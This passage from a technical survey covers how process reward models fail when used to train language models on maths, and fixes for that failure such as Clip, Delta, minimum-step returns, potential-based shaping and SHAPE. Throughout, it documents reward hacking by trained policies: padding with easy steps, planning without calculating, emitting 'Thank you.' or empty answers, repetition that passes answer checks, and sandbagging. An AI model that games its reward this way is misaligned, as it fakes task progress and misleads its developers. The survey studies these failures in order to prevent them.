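Subtracting 1 from every PRM score is enough to switch from one case to the other. The ranking of individual steps stays the same, but every step reward in the example is now zero or negative. With the outcome reward of 1 included, the totals become 0.60 for A, −0.30 for B, −1.00 for C and −1.05 for D. The padding no longer helps D, but the one-sentence solution E from the earlier example, which scored 1.0, now has a total of 0 and beats B. A policy can then score higher by writing nothing of substance than by reaching a correct answer through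 a few doubtful steps.

Work on shortening solutions has found evidence of a similar collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses GRPO with a length penalty on wrong answers, where a wrong solution of $\ell$ tokens earns $-\beta\ell$. Longer wrong solutions get lower advantages, and the effect accumulates over thousands of updates until the policy stops reasoning at length. Although this penalty involves no PRM, a run of negative step rewards has much the same effect on a long solution.

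The effect is worst when every solution in a group is wrong, because their scores then differ only because of length. Under the usual GRPO formula, normalisation magnifies small differences in length just as it does small differences in style. In a group of two wrong solutions, the advantages are exactly +1 and −1 even if the lengths differ by a single token. The paper describes the advantages as growing without limit when the lengths are nearly equal, but under this formula they stay bounded.

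### Dividing by the number of steps

Because the problem comes from adding step scores, an obvious remedy is to average them. Wang, Tian and colleagues' method, PASS, does this with a component called Divide-Length, which turns the cumulative objective into an average value per unit of length. A constant reward on every step, whether positive or negative, then yields the same result for short and long solutions. PASS also standardises step, outcome and format rewards separately and groups text into chunks of similar value. The full method improved accuracy over GRPO baselines in both mathematics and question answering.

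Averaging the step scores still leaves an incentive to pad. D's average is 6.95/8 = 0.869, slightly higher than A's 2.6/3 = 0.867. Without its padding, D would have only its last step and an average of 0.3. Any step that scores above the current average raises it, so a policy can offset a bad step by adding easy ones that score well.

Averaging the step scores helps because the result can never exceed 1. Once the outcome reward is added, A has 1.867 and D has 0.869, and no amount of padding can lift D above A. Padding can still raise a solution's rank among solutions that all have wrong answers or all have right ones. Averaging also reduces the penalty for a low-scoring step as solutions get longer. If one step's score drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the average falls by 0.23 in a three-step solution but by only 0.09 in an eight-step solution.

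Gao and colleagues tested averaging by repeating the last sentence of a solution, "The answer is: 110". With enough repetitions, the edited solution got a higher return than the original. A penalty on each step failed this test too, and nonsense steps and repeated middle steps could still raise the return. For a padding step that scores 0.95 to lower the return, a fixed penalty has to exceed 0.95, but a penalty that large also makes the reward for every step of solution A negative.

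### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit what a solution can earn from its steps. Write $v_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$, and $r_k$ for the reward that training uses. The Clip mechanism subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything positive that remains:

$$r_k = \min(v_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

A step at or above the threshold gets 0, and a step below it loses the difference. With a threshold of 0.7, all three steps of A get 0. B loses 0.1 and 0.2 on its two doubtful steps. C loses 0.5 on its last step, and D loses 0.4.

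| Solution | Sum after Clip | Total with outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.76 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.06 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.91 |

D's seven padding steps are now worth nothing, and A has the highest advantage. The repeated passages in the editing tests also lost their value, and under Clip each repetition lowered the return further.

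Clip sets an upper limit on the total but no lower limit. A correct solution with eleven steps that each score 0.6 would lose 1.1 and end with −0.1, less than the 0 that the one-sentence solution E would get. Clip therefore moves training somewhat towards the early-stopping case, by an amount that depends on the threshold. Gao and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that most steps get 0.

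The Delta mechanism limits the return by subtracting each step's successor. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} v_k - v_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ v_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K. \end{cases}$$

When these rewards are summed from step $k$ onward, each score except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(v_k - v_{k+1}) + (v_{k+1} - v_{k+2}) + \dots + (v_{K-2} - v_{K-1}) + v_{K-1} = v_k.$$

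Everything after $v_k$ cancels. With the outcome reward added, the return at step $k$ is

$$G_k = \alpha v_k + \text{Correct}(q,s) \quad \text{for } k < K,$$

and at the last step it is the outcome reward alone. Each step is thus credited with its own score and the final result, whatever the scores of the steps that follow.

For A, the rewards under Delta are 0.1, 0.8 and 0. With the outcome reward, the returns are 1.9, 1.8 and 1. For D, the rewards are all 0 except the seventh of eight, which is 0.95, so the return is 0.95 at each of the first seven steps and 0 at the last. Under plain summation, the return at D's first step would have been 6.95.

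With Delta, the rewards of a whole solution add up to $v_1$ plus the outcome reward, so only the first step's score affects the total. Later scores still matter because the algorithm updates each step using the rewards from that step onward. A high score at step $k$ raises the return from that step, while the matching subtraction falls on step $k-1$ and so isn't included in that return. Delta uses the opposite sign from potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in potential from one state to the next and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

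Delta stops a step from gaining merely because more steps follow it, but a step still benefits if the PRM overrates it. Each padding step in D gets 0.95 from the PRM, more than the 0.8 that A's second step gets for real work. This may be why the researchers got their best greedy accuracy by applying Clip first and Delta second. In the example, before the outcome reward is added, the combination gives B's two doubtful steps −0.1 and −0.2 and every other step 0. The weak last steps of C and D get no step-level penalty because Delta ignores the last step's score, but both solutions have wrong answers and earn no outcome reward.

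The main comparison on MATH used the small model, with accuracy measured both by greedy decoding and by ordinary random sampling.

| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + summed scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correctness + normalised scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Correctness + normalised scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
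| Correctness + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip and Delta prevent the collapse, while normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed it. It is less clear whether the repaired PRM adds much to the correctness reward. The best greedy result is 0.86 points above correctness alone. This gain looks small next to the 1.66-point change in greedy accuracy from sampling four solutions per question instead of one, in a separate test with correctness as the only reward.

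Gao and colleagues then applied the combination to six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with using the correctness reward alone, this raised sampled accuracy on MATH for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Greedy accuracy rose by less than a point for five and fell for the sixth. The largest reported gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose sampled accuracy rose from 52.76 to 81.22 per cent. Most of that gain came from the correctness reward, which alone raised accuracy to 79.95 per cent.

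### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to a mismatch in how developers use PRM scores: they often rank solutions by their lowest step score when selecting among them, but add the step scores up in training. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well.

If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $K$ steps, the return at step $k$ is

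$$G_k = \begin{cases} \min(v_k, \dots, v_K) & k \le w \\ 0 & k > w. \end{cases}$$

The lowest-scoring step and every step before it get that step's score, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led the model there. Later steps get nothing because they don't change the minimum. The return always stays within the range of the PRM's scores, however long the solution is.

To fit this into existing training code, which sums rewards, Cheng and colleagues reweight each score with a softmax:

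$$r_k = \frac{e^{-v_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-v_j/T}}\; v_k.$$

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step, and the sum of rewards approaches that step's score. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in most of the training, D's step rewards add up to 0.31, close to its lowest score of 0.3. A's add up to 0.84, and its lowest score is 0.8.

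Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training, in which the first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. Their PRM, which can give negative scores, gave the planning steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the working steps 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Under summation, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps have negative returns, including the one that scored 0.90. Such updates push the policy towards planning and away from calculating.

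With the softmax at $T = 1$, all nine returns are negative, and the largest penalty, −0.32, falls on the fifth step, the first with a negative score. Training uses $T = 0.1$, at which the same calculation gives the first five steps about −0.66 each, so the four good steps before the mistake receive as large a penalty as the mistake.

### Results with PURE

The researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared rewards from the PRM alone, from final-answer checks alone, and from a mixture in which the PRM scored solutions to every problem and a tenth of the problems also had an answer check.

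When step scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, with or without the answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for the untrained model. Runs that used the minimum step score were stable for more than 200 training steps, and matched the answer-check run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

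| Base model | Untrained | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM + 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

These averages give equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes, and each comes from the best checkpoint saved during a run. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture's lead comes mostly from one competition set, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 per cent and the other two rewards each scored 60.0. The averages on the other four benchmarks are 46.0 for the mixture, 45.4 for the PRM alone and 45.3 for answer checks alone. The results for the other two models support mixing more strongly, because the mixture still leads by at least about 2.5 points when AMC23 is excluded.

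The runs that used only a PRM needed no reference answers during reinforcement learning, but the PRM had already been trained on a large set of human judgements. The comparison of training speed doesn't include the work of collecting those judgements.

### Three ways the reward still failed

Cheng and colleagues sort the reward hacking they saw into three kinds, each with its own cause.

In the first, the model plans but never solves. One solution to a trigonometry problem lists seven stages, from rewriting the expression to combining the results, without putting in any numbers. Summation causes this by widening the gap between steps that score well and steps that are harder to get right. Using the minimum step score instead removes most of the benefit of planning without solving, because a long plan can't make up for a bad calculation.

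In another case, the model writes its whole solution as one step. The cause was a baseline that subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions at every step. Suppose that average is 0.2, and two solutions have the same total reward. The baseline subtracts 0.6 from a three-step solution and 1.6 from an eight-step one. Blank lines marked where steps ended, so the model learned to leave out blank lines. Cheng and colleagues solved this with a baseline computed over tokens and divided by the maximum permitted length, which does not depend on how many steps a solution has.

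The last kind is the hardest to prevent. The model writes "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it gives these harmless phrases high scores even when no solution follows. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum makes no difference to a response with one step. It may even favour such responses, since it removes any reward for adding steps. Tiwari and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in a policy that wrote only an opening sentence.

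This happened in every PURE run that relied on the PRM alone. In the main run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while scores on the answer checks fell sharply. The researchers recorded these scores but did not use them for training. Using answer checks as a reward on a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable, probably because an empty response always fails the check, so a policy that gave one to every problem would lose reward on that tenth.

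That protection has limits. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in a mixed run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed. Up to training step 360, long and repetitive solutions had appeared only among wrong answers. At step 361 the answer check began to pass some of them as correct, and by step 365 accuracy had collapsed. The check looked only at the final answer, so it could pass a solution that gave the right number but repeated itself at enormous length.

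Cheng and colleagues blame these falsely rewarded solutions for the collapse. They tried setting the reward to 0 whenever a measure of repeated text exceeded a threshold, but this helped little because the model switched to repeating the same content in near-synonyms, which the measure did not detect. This result fits their explanation, but the repetitive solutions could also have been an early symptom of a policy already breaking down under the doubled step rewards. A run with doubled step rewards and a check that caught all repetition would help distinguish between the two explanations.

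### Whether the worst step decides

PURE assumes that a solution is only as good as its worst step. This assumption is natural for a proof or a chain of calculations in which each step depends on the one before, because a single error can invalidate everything after it. Most mathematical solutions have this structure, but there are important exceptions.

Using the minimum step score as the return penalises self-correction. A model may abandon a failed approach and start again. The failed attempt has a low score, which determines the return of the whole solution even if the rest is flawless. Training then discourages the model from exploring ideas that might not work, although such exploration is useful on hard problems. The penalty would be smaller with a PRM that scores each step by the chance of eventual success, because it might score the failed attempt as recoverable.

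Scoring errors also give the minimum a length bias, in the opposite direction to the sum's. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5 per cent of good steps, independently of one another. A three-step solution with no mistakes then has an 86 per cent chance ($0.95^3$) of receiving no wrongly low scores, while a twenty-step solution with no mistakes has only a 36 per cent chance. Longer correct solutions therefore get lower returns on average.

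Taking the minimum also discards nearly all the other information in the PRM's scores. A solution whose lowest score is 0.5 gets the same value whether one step has that score or five do. In C, the first two steps score 0.9 but have a return of 0.2, the same as the step that ruined the solution. *Save the Good Prefix* criticises outcome rewards for not crediting partial progress, and taking the minimum reintroduces that problem in a method meant to give finer feedback.

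A less obvious problem is that a high-scoring step in a good solution can get the least credit. In A, the lowest score is 0.8 at the second step, so the returns are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The third step gets 0 despite scoring 0.9, because it comes after the worst step. A return of 0 is lenient to later steps when the worst score is negative, but it penalises them when every score is positive. The softmax reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

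Cheng and colleagues tested how closely training should follow the exact minimum. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 42.8 per cent at $T = 0.01$, 45.6 at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8 at $T = 1$, so the soft minimum at $T = 0.1$ did better than the nearly exact one at $T = 0.01$. This evidence is weak. The researchers describe the test as using the mixed reward, but the figures for $T = 0.1$ match those of the PRM-only run in the main results on every benchmark.

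### Training a PRM on the weakest link

The same assumption can also help train the PRM itself. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) start from solutions marked only as right or wrong and try to work out which step was at fault. They treat a solution as wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong.

Their PRM estimates, for each prefix, the probability $p_t$ that it contains an error. A softmax then combines these estimates into a single prediction for the whole solution:

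$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{K} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{p_j/\tau}}.$$

Training compares the combined prediction $\hat p$ with whether the final answer was wrong. Prefixes with higher error estimates get more weight, so the PRM learns to attribute a wrong answer to particular prefixes while it learns to detect errors. If the estimates for three prefixes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, $\hat p$ is 0.76 at $\tau = 0.2$ and 0.45 at $\tau = 1$.

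Taking the highest estimate directly would follow the assumption more strictly, but it did not work. The last prefix contains the whole solution, including any error, so the PRM could predict the outcome from it alone. The PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the end, which effectively made it an ORM. The softmax avoids this by giving every prefix some weight.

Jia and colleagues trained their PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions without the step labels. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, it had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method that learned from outcomes and 27.8 for training on the original step labels. It was also slightly better at choosing among sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems, with an average accuracy of 55.2 per cent, against 54.2 for the next best PRM and 50.2 for majority vote. PRMs trained on human labels are still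 much better at finding errors. The one that Cheng and colleagues built scored 57.5 on ProcessBench.

These results use $\tau = 1$, which is only loosely a weakest-link rule. Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the most suspicious prefix can have at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of the least suspicious, so the combined prediction is closer to an average than to a maximum. In a separate comparison using human-labelled data and a different base model, $\tau = 0.2$, which gives more weight to the most suspicious prefixes, worked best. The best value of $\tau$ therefore seems to depend on the data and the model.

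The assumption also fails whenever flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, because training on outcome labels then pushes the PRM to accept the faulty steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave reinforcement learning with their PRM to future work. Because their PRM needs only outcome labels, they suggest retraining it alongside the policy so that it could learn from new kinds of padding as they appear.

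## Rewarding progress instead of step quality

A PRM that scores each step on its own quality can reward padding. A restatement of the question, for example, is correct and relevant, so it can score highly without bringing the solution any closer to an answer. A reward for progress instead measures how much a step changes the chance of eventual success, so the restatement receives no reward.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a search that can keep only two partial solutions. One starts with a 0.60 chance of success, and its possible next steps change it to 0.70, 0.55 or 0.50. The other starts at 0.30, and its next steps change it to 0.50, 0.35 or 0.25. A search that ranks the results by their chance of success keeps 0.70 and 0.55, even though the step to 0.55 made success less likely. It discards the step from 0.30 to 0.50, which is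 the largest improvement of the six.

In the four-solution example, suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before the first step and 1 or 0 after the exact-match check on the answer. The values in between are invented.

| Solution | Final answer | Chance of success, from question to checked answer | Progress of each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 |
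| B | correct | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | wrong | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.7 | −0.5 |
| D | wrong | 0.5 eight times, then 0 | 0 seven times, then −0.5 | −0.5 |

D's seven easy steps now earn no reward, and neither would any further easy steps. The totals depend only on the starting chance of success and the final answer, because the values in between cancel.

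### Potential-based shaping

The same cancellation underlies a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Researchers had been giving reinforcement learning agents extra rewards to speed up learning, and some agents learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task. One agent, meant to ride a bicycle to a goal, rode in a loop and collected the same bonus repeatedly.

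The theorem applies to any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Let $s_0$ be the question alone and $s_k$ the question followed by the first $k$ steps. Potential-based shaping adds

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})$$

to the reward for step $k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. According to the theorem, this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

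Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for tasks that end. The discounted sum of the extra rewards over $K$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{k-1}F_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{k}\Phi(s_k) - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{k}\Phi(s_k) = \gamma^{K}\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the end state has a potential of zero, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every solution to the same question. Shaping therefore subtracts the same constant from every policy's expected return, so the best policy does not change.

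The theorem also has a converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no other reward based on single transitions preserves the optimal policies in every task, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward. The paper also corrects a common misstatement by noting that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, although a policy cannot raise its total by looping.

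The proof does not require the potential to be accurate. If a PRM wrongly raises its estimate of D's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.95 during the padding, D gains 0.45 there and loses 0.95 at the last step, so its total is still −0.5.

Without discounting, ending A at 1, as the table does, is equivalent to following the rule that the end state has a potential of zero. Under that rule, A's last step gets a shaping reward of −0.8, and adding the outcome reward of 1 gives the same 0.2 as in the table.

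This guarantee limits how much shaping can help. With exact shaping and no discounting, the return at step $k$ is

$$G_k = \text{Correct}(q,s) - \Phi(s_{k-1}).$$

The potential in this formula depends only on what came before the step, so it works as a baseline, like the critic in PPO. A good baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. C's three steps have returns of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, so training on this solution still discourages the two good steps. If the algorithm normalises the totals across the group instead, A and B get +1 and C and D get −1, as they do with outcome rewards alone.

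Under Delta, a step's return still includes its own score, so each padding step in D has a return of 0.95 instead of −0.5.

Shaping also removes the sensitivity to a constant offset, which could turn an incentive to pad into an incentive to stop early when step rewards are simply summed. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that adding a constant $c$ to the potential changes each step's reward by $-c(1-\gamma)$, which is zero without discounting, except for the last step's, which changes by $-c$. Since every solution has a last step, the ranking of solutions stays the same.

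### Where the guarantee fails

The condition on the end state is the easiest to overlook. In an example from Grześ, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With little discounting, the shaped rewards are close to 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to finish in the first state, even though its actual reward is 0.

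With a PRM, it is easy to leave the end potential nonzero by mistake, because the model scores a finished solution like any other prefix. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model as the potential, and the shaping rewards for a response add up to the model's score for the finished response. The shaping theorem does not guarantee in general that the optimal policy stays the same in this case, because the shaping amounts to a learned score for the whole solution. Solutions cut off by a length limit also need an end potential of zero.

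The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the one used in training. Suppose the shaping term uses 0.9 while training does not discount. A step that leaves the potential at 0.5 then gets 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so each extra step of this kind slightly lowers the total reward. If the potential stays at −0.5 instead, each step gets +0.05, and the model can raise its total reward by padding the solution.

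Researchers disagree about whether the potential may change during training, as it would if developers kept retraining the PRM. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's proof in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that a changing potential still preserves the optimal policy. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a training failure to a changing potential, even though the shaping rewards were only about 5 per cent as large as the base reward.

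The two positions are compatible, because the proof depends on how the code computes the rewards. Devlin and Kudenko give each state the potential it had when the agent reached it, and use that same number at the end of one step and the start of the next. If the PRM changes in between, the same prefix might score 0.6 at the end of step 1 and 0.4 at the start of step 2, so the two values no longer cancel and 0.2 is left over. Developers can avoid this by scoring all the solutions in a group with one version of the PRM and updating it only between batches.

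Clipping negative rewards to zero breaks the cancellation more thoroughly. A policy that lowers the potential from 0.5 to 0.3 and then restores it normally earns −0.2 and +0.2, which sum to zero. With clipping, each round trip earns 0.2, and the policy can repeat it any number of times.

Normalising individual step rewards can bring back the incentive to pad. If the average progress of a step in the group is −0.05, subtracting that average gives each of D's useless steps a reward of +0.05. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, applies GRPO's normalisation to a difference in potential. It presents the theorem as support for the form of its reward but claims no guarantee for the method as a whole.

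Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the optimal policies. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid containing lava, where the potential is the negative of the remaining distance divided by the maximum distance. From halfway, a step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because it ends the episode and resets the potential to zero. The shaping rewards cancel over a whole episode, so only the task reward distinguishes dying in the lava from reaching the goal, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal has little experience of that reward. The same problem applies to language models, since developers usually stop training well before the policy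 is optimal.

### Measuring progress with another solver

Because exact shaping works only as a baseline, a progress reward has to depart from it to change the average direction of training. Setlur and colleagues do so with process advantage verifiers (PAVs). A PAV predicts how much a step changes the success rate of a separate model, which they call the prover $\mu$. The progress of step $a_k$ is

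$$A^{\mu}(s_{k-1}, a_k) = Q^{\mu}(s_{k-1}, a_k) - V^{\mu}(s_{k-1}),$$

where $V^\mu$ is the prover's chance of success before the step and $Q^\mu$ its chance afterwards. Training credits the step with $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step.

This update counts only the step's own progress. If it also counted the progress of every later step, the prover's values would cancel and leave an outcome reward with a baseline. The extra signal in a PAV therefore comes from leaving out later progress, which the shaping theorem does not cover.

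The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same model, the credit for a step becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. The second term is a baseline, so on average the update points in the same direction as one based on outcomes alone. Progress measured under a weak policy is also close to zero at most steps, because the policy rarely succeeds from any point.

A very strong prover doesn't help either. In one example, a policy solving a pair of linear equations writes either a correct step or a false equation. A strong prover recovers from the false equation and still finds the answer, so both steps have zero progress. A less capable prover succeeds only from the correct step, so its success rate shows which step was better.

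Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding a strong prover's success rate after each step, without subtracting the rate before it. The policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased question, so each rephrasing earned a high reward. This is the same padding problem, even though the score was a reasonable estimate of the prover's chance of success.

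A useful prover distinguishes between good and bad steps, and its ranking of steps mostly agrees with what helps the policy. One way to build such a prover is to sample $K$ attempts from the policy and keep a correct one if there is any. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time after a good step and 5 per cent after a bad one. With four attempts the rates are 59 and 19 per cent, so the gap grows from 15 points to 40. With 64 attempts they are almost 100 and 96 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 4 points. A prover weaker than the policy can still be useful if it distinguishes between steps and isn't too misaligned with the policy.

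The reported gains, from 2024–25, were large for the time. Setlur and colleagues note that earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2 per cent. With Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, step-by-step search guided by PAVs was over 8 per cent more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Reinforcement learning with PAVs needed about a sixth as many samples as training on outcomes alone. Because the search comparison changed both the scorer and the search method, it can't show how much of the gain came from measuring progress.

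### A bound on what progress can earn

Another approach gives up exact invariance and limits how much the step rewards can matter. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides a solution into segments and uses no learned PRM. At each boundary, it makes the policy answer immediately several times, with a limit of about 16 tokens, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential. The policy is a weaker solver when it has to answer at once than when it thinks at full length, so the policy under this limit is in effect a separate prover.

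The advantage of segment $k$ is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\big),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The factor $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 therefore loses up to 0.08 before the weight $\alpha$ is applied, while the same segment at a potential of 0.1 loses at most 0.01. The method deliberately breaks the discounting rule in order to charge for length, and it charges most when the solution is already close to succeeding.

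Ai and colleagues replace the invariance theorem with outcome dominance, the property that every correct solution receives more total reward than any incorrect one. The proof needs only potentials between 0 and 1 and factors $\gamma_k$ no greater than 1. For a wrong solution, $R = 0$, and

$$\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\gamma_k\Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_{k-1})\big) \le \alpha\big(\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0)\big) \le \alpha,$$

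because lowering $\gamma_k$ can only reduce the sum. In a correct solution, the change in potential is never worse than −1, so each segment contributes at least $1-\alpha$. The worst case is a single segment that takes the potential from 1 to 0. Every correct solution therefore beats every wrong one if

$$1-\alpha > \alpha, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \alpha < 0.5.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used in training, a correct solution earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3. This bound holds even if the potentials are meaningless, so it is more useful against reward hacking than a claim that assumes the PRM is accurate. The bound does not prevent individual segments of a wrong solution from earning positive credit. A solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer also still counts as correct.

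The proof also depends on adding the outcome reward once per segment. If an implementation added it only once per solution, the length penalty could reduce a long correct solution's reward by more than the proof allows. In the worst case, its total reward would be $1 - \alpha(1 + 0.1(K-1))$ for $K$ segments. With $\alpha = 0.3$, that is 0.49 for 8 segments but 0.25 for 16, which is less than the 0.3 that a wrong solution could receive.

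A second calculation in the paper limits how large the length penalty can be. A segment that raises the potential gets a positive shaping reward only if $\gamma_k > \Phi(s_{k-1})/\Phi(s_k)$. With eight sampled answers per boundary, the strictest case is a rise from 7/8 to 1, which requires $\gamma_k$ to exceed 0.875. Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed when they let $\gamma_k$ fall as low as 0.7, and call the collapse mathematically inevitable. That claim is too strong, because a minimum of 0.8 also violates the condition but lowered the AIME 2024 score by only 0.8 points.

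SHAPE raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and shortened solutions. The comparison includes meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), an earlier method that rewards each segment according to the gap between the final outcome and the potential at the segment's start.

| Base model | GRPO: accuracy, tokens | MRT: accuracy, tokens | SHAPE: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1, 6,111 | 51.9, 4,632 | 54.7, 4,165 |
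| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6, 5,416 | 57.1, 4,238 | 59.4, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4, 9,650 | 74.2, 8,295 | 77.5, 7,404 |

Ai and colleagues argue that MRT encourages "sandbagging", in which a policy moves into a bad position to earn a larger bonus for recovering. In their runs, the share of segments that lowered the potential spiked late in training under MRT but declined steadily under SHAPE. Ordinary training instability could also explain the spike. If training applies each MRT advantage only to its own segment, a segment that lowers the potential gains nothing from the later recovery.

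### Step rewards that multiply to a chance of success

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) builds the link to the outcome into the PRM itself. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ takes the solution into a state from which it can't reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is the product

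$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

They use $\log S(t)$ as the potential, without discounting, so the reward for a step is

$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

The rewards add up to $\log S(K)$, the logarithm of the predicted chance that the whole solution is correct. Each reward is zero or negative, so padding cannot raise the total. If the scores in the running example stood for $1-h$, the products would be 0.65 for A, 0.19 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.21 for D. D's padding would no longer put it first, although D would still rank just above the correct solution B. The one-sentence solution E, with a score of 1.0, would rank first.

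CRM's training should discourage that last result. It raises $S(K)$ for correct solutions. For wrong ones, it lowers $S(K)$ and raises the predicted probability of an error at the labelled first wrong step. A model trained on enough unfinished solutions would learn to give E a low value. But this protection depends on the training data, because the shaping theorem doesn't apply. The end potential is $\log S(K)$ rather than zero, and the researchers use CRM without a verified outcome reward, so the policy maximises the model's own estimate of success.

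The researchers trained CRM and the other reward models on the *Math-Shepherd* data. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, generated by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, CRM reached 56.6 per cent, against 54.6 for an ordinary PRM and 49.2 for an ORM. With only eight solutions, the ordinary PRM did better, at 54.2 per cent against 53.0. In a step-by-step search with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 100 samples, CRM reached 63.0 per cent and the best alternative 58.8. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning with CRM matched training on verified answers, whereas with other reward models, rewards kept rising as accuracy fell.

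### Paying only for new highs

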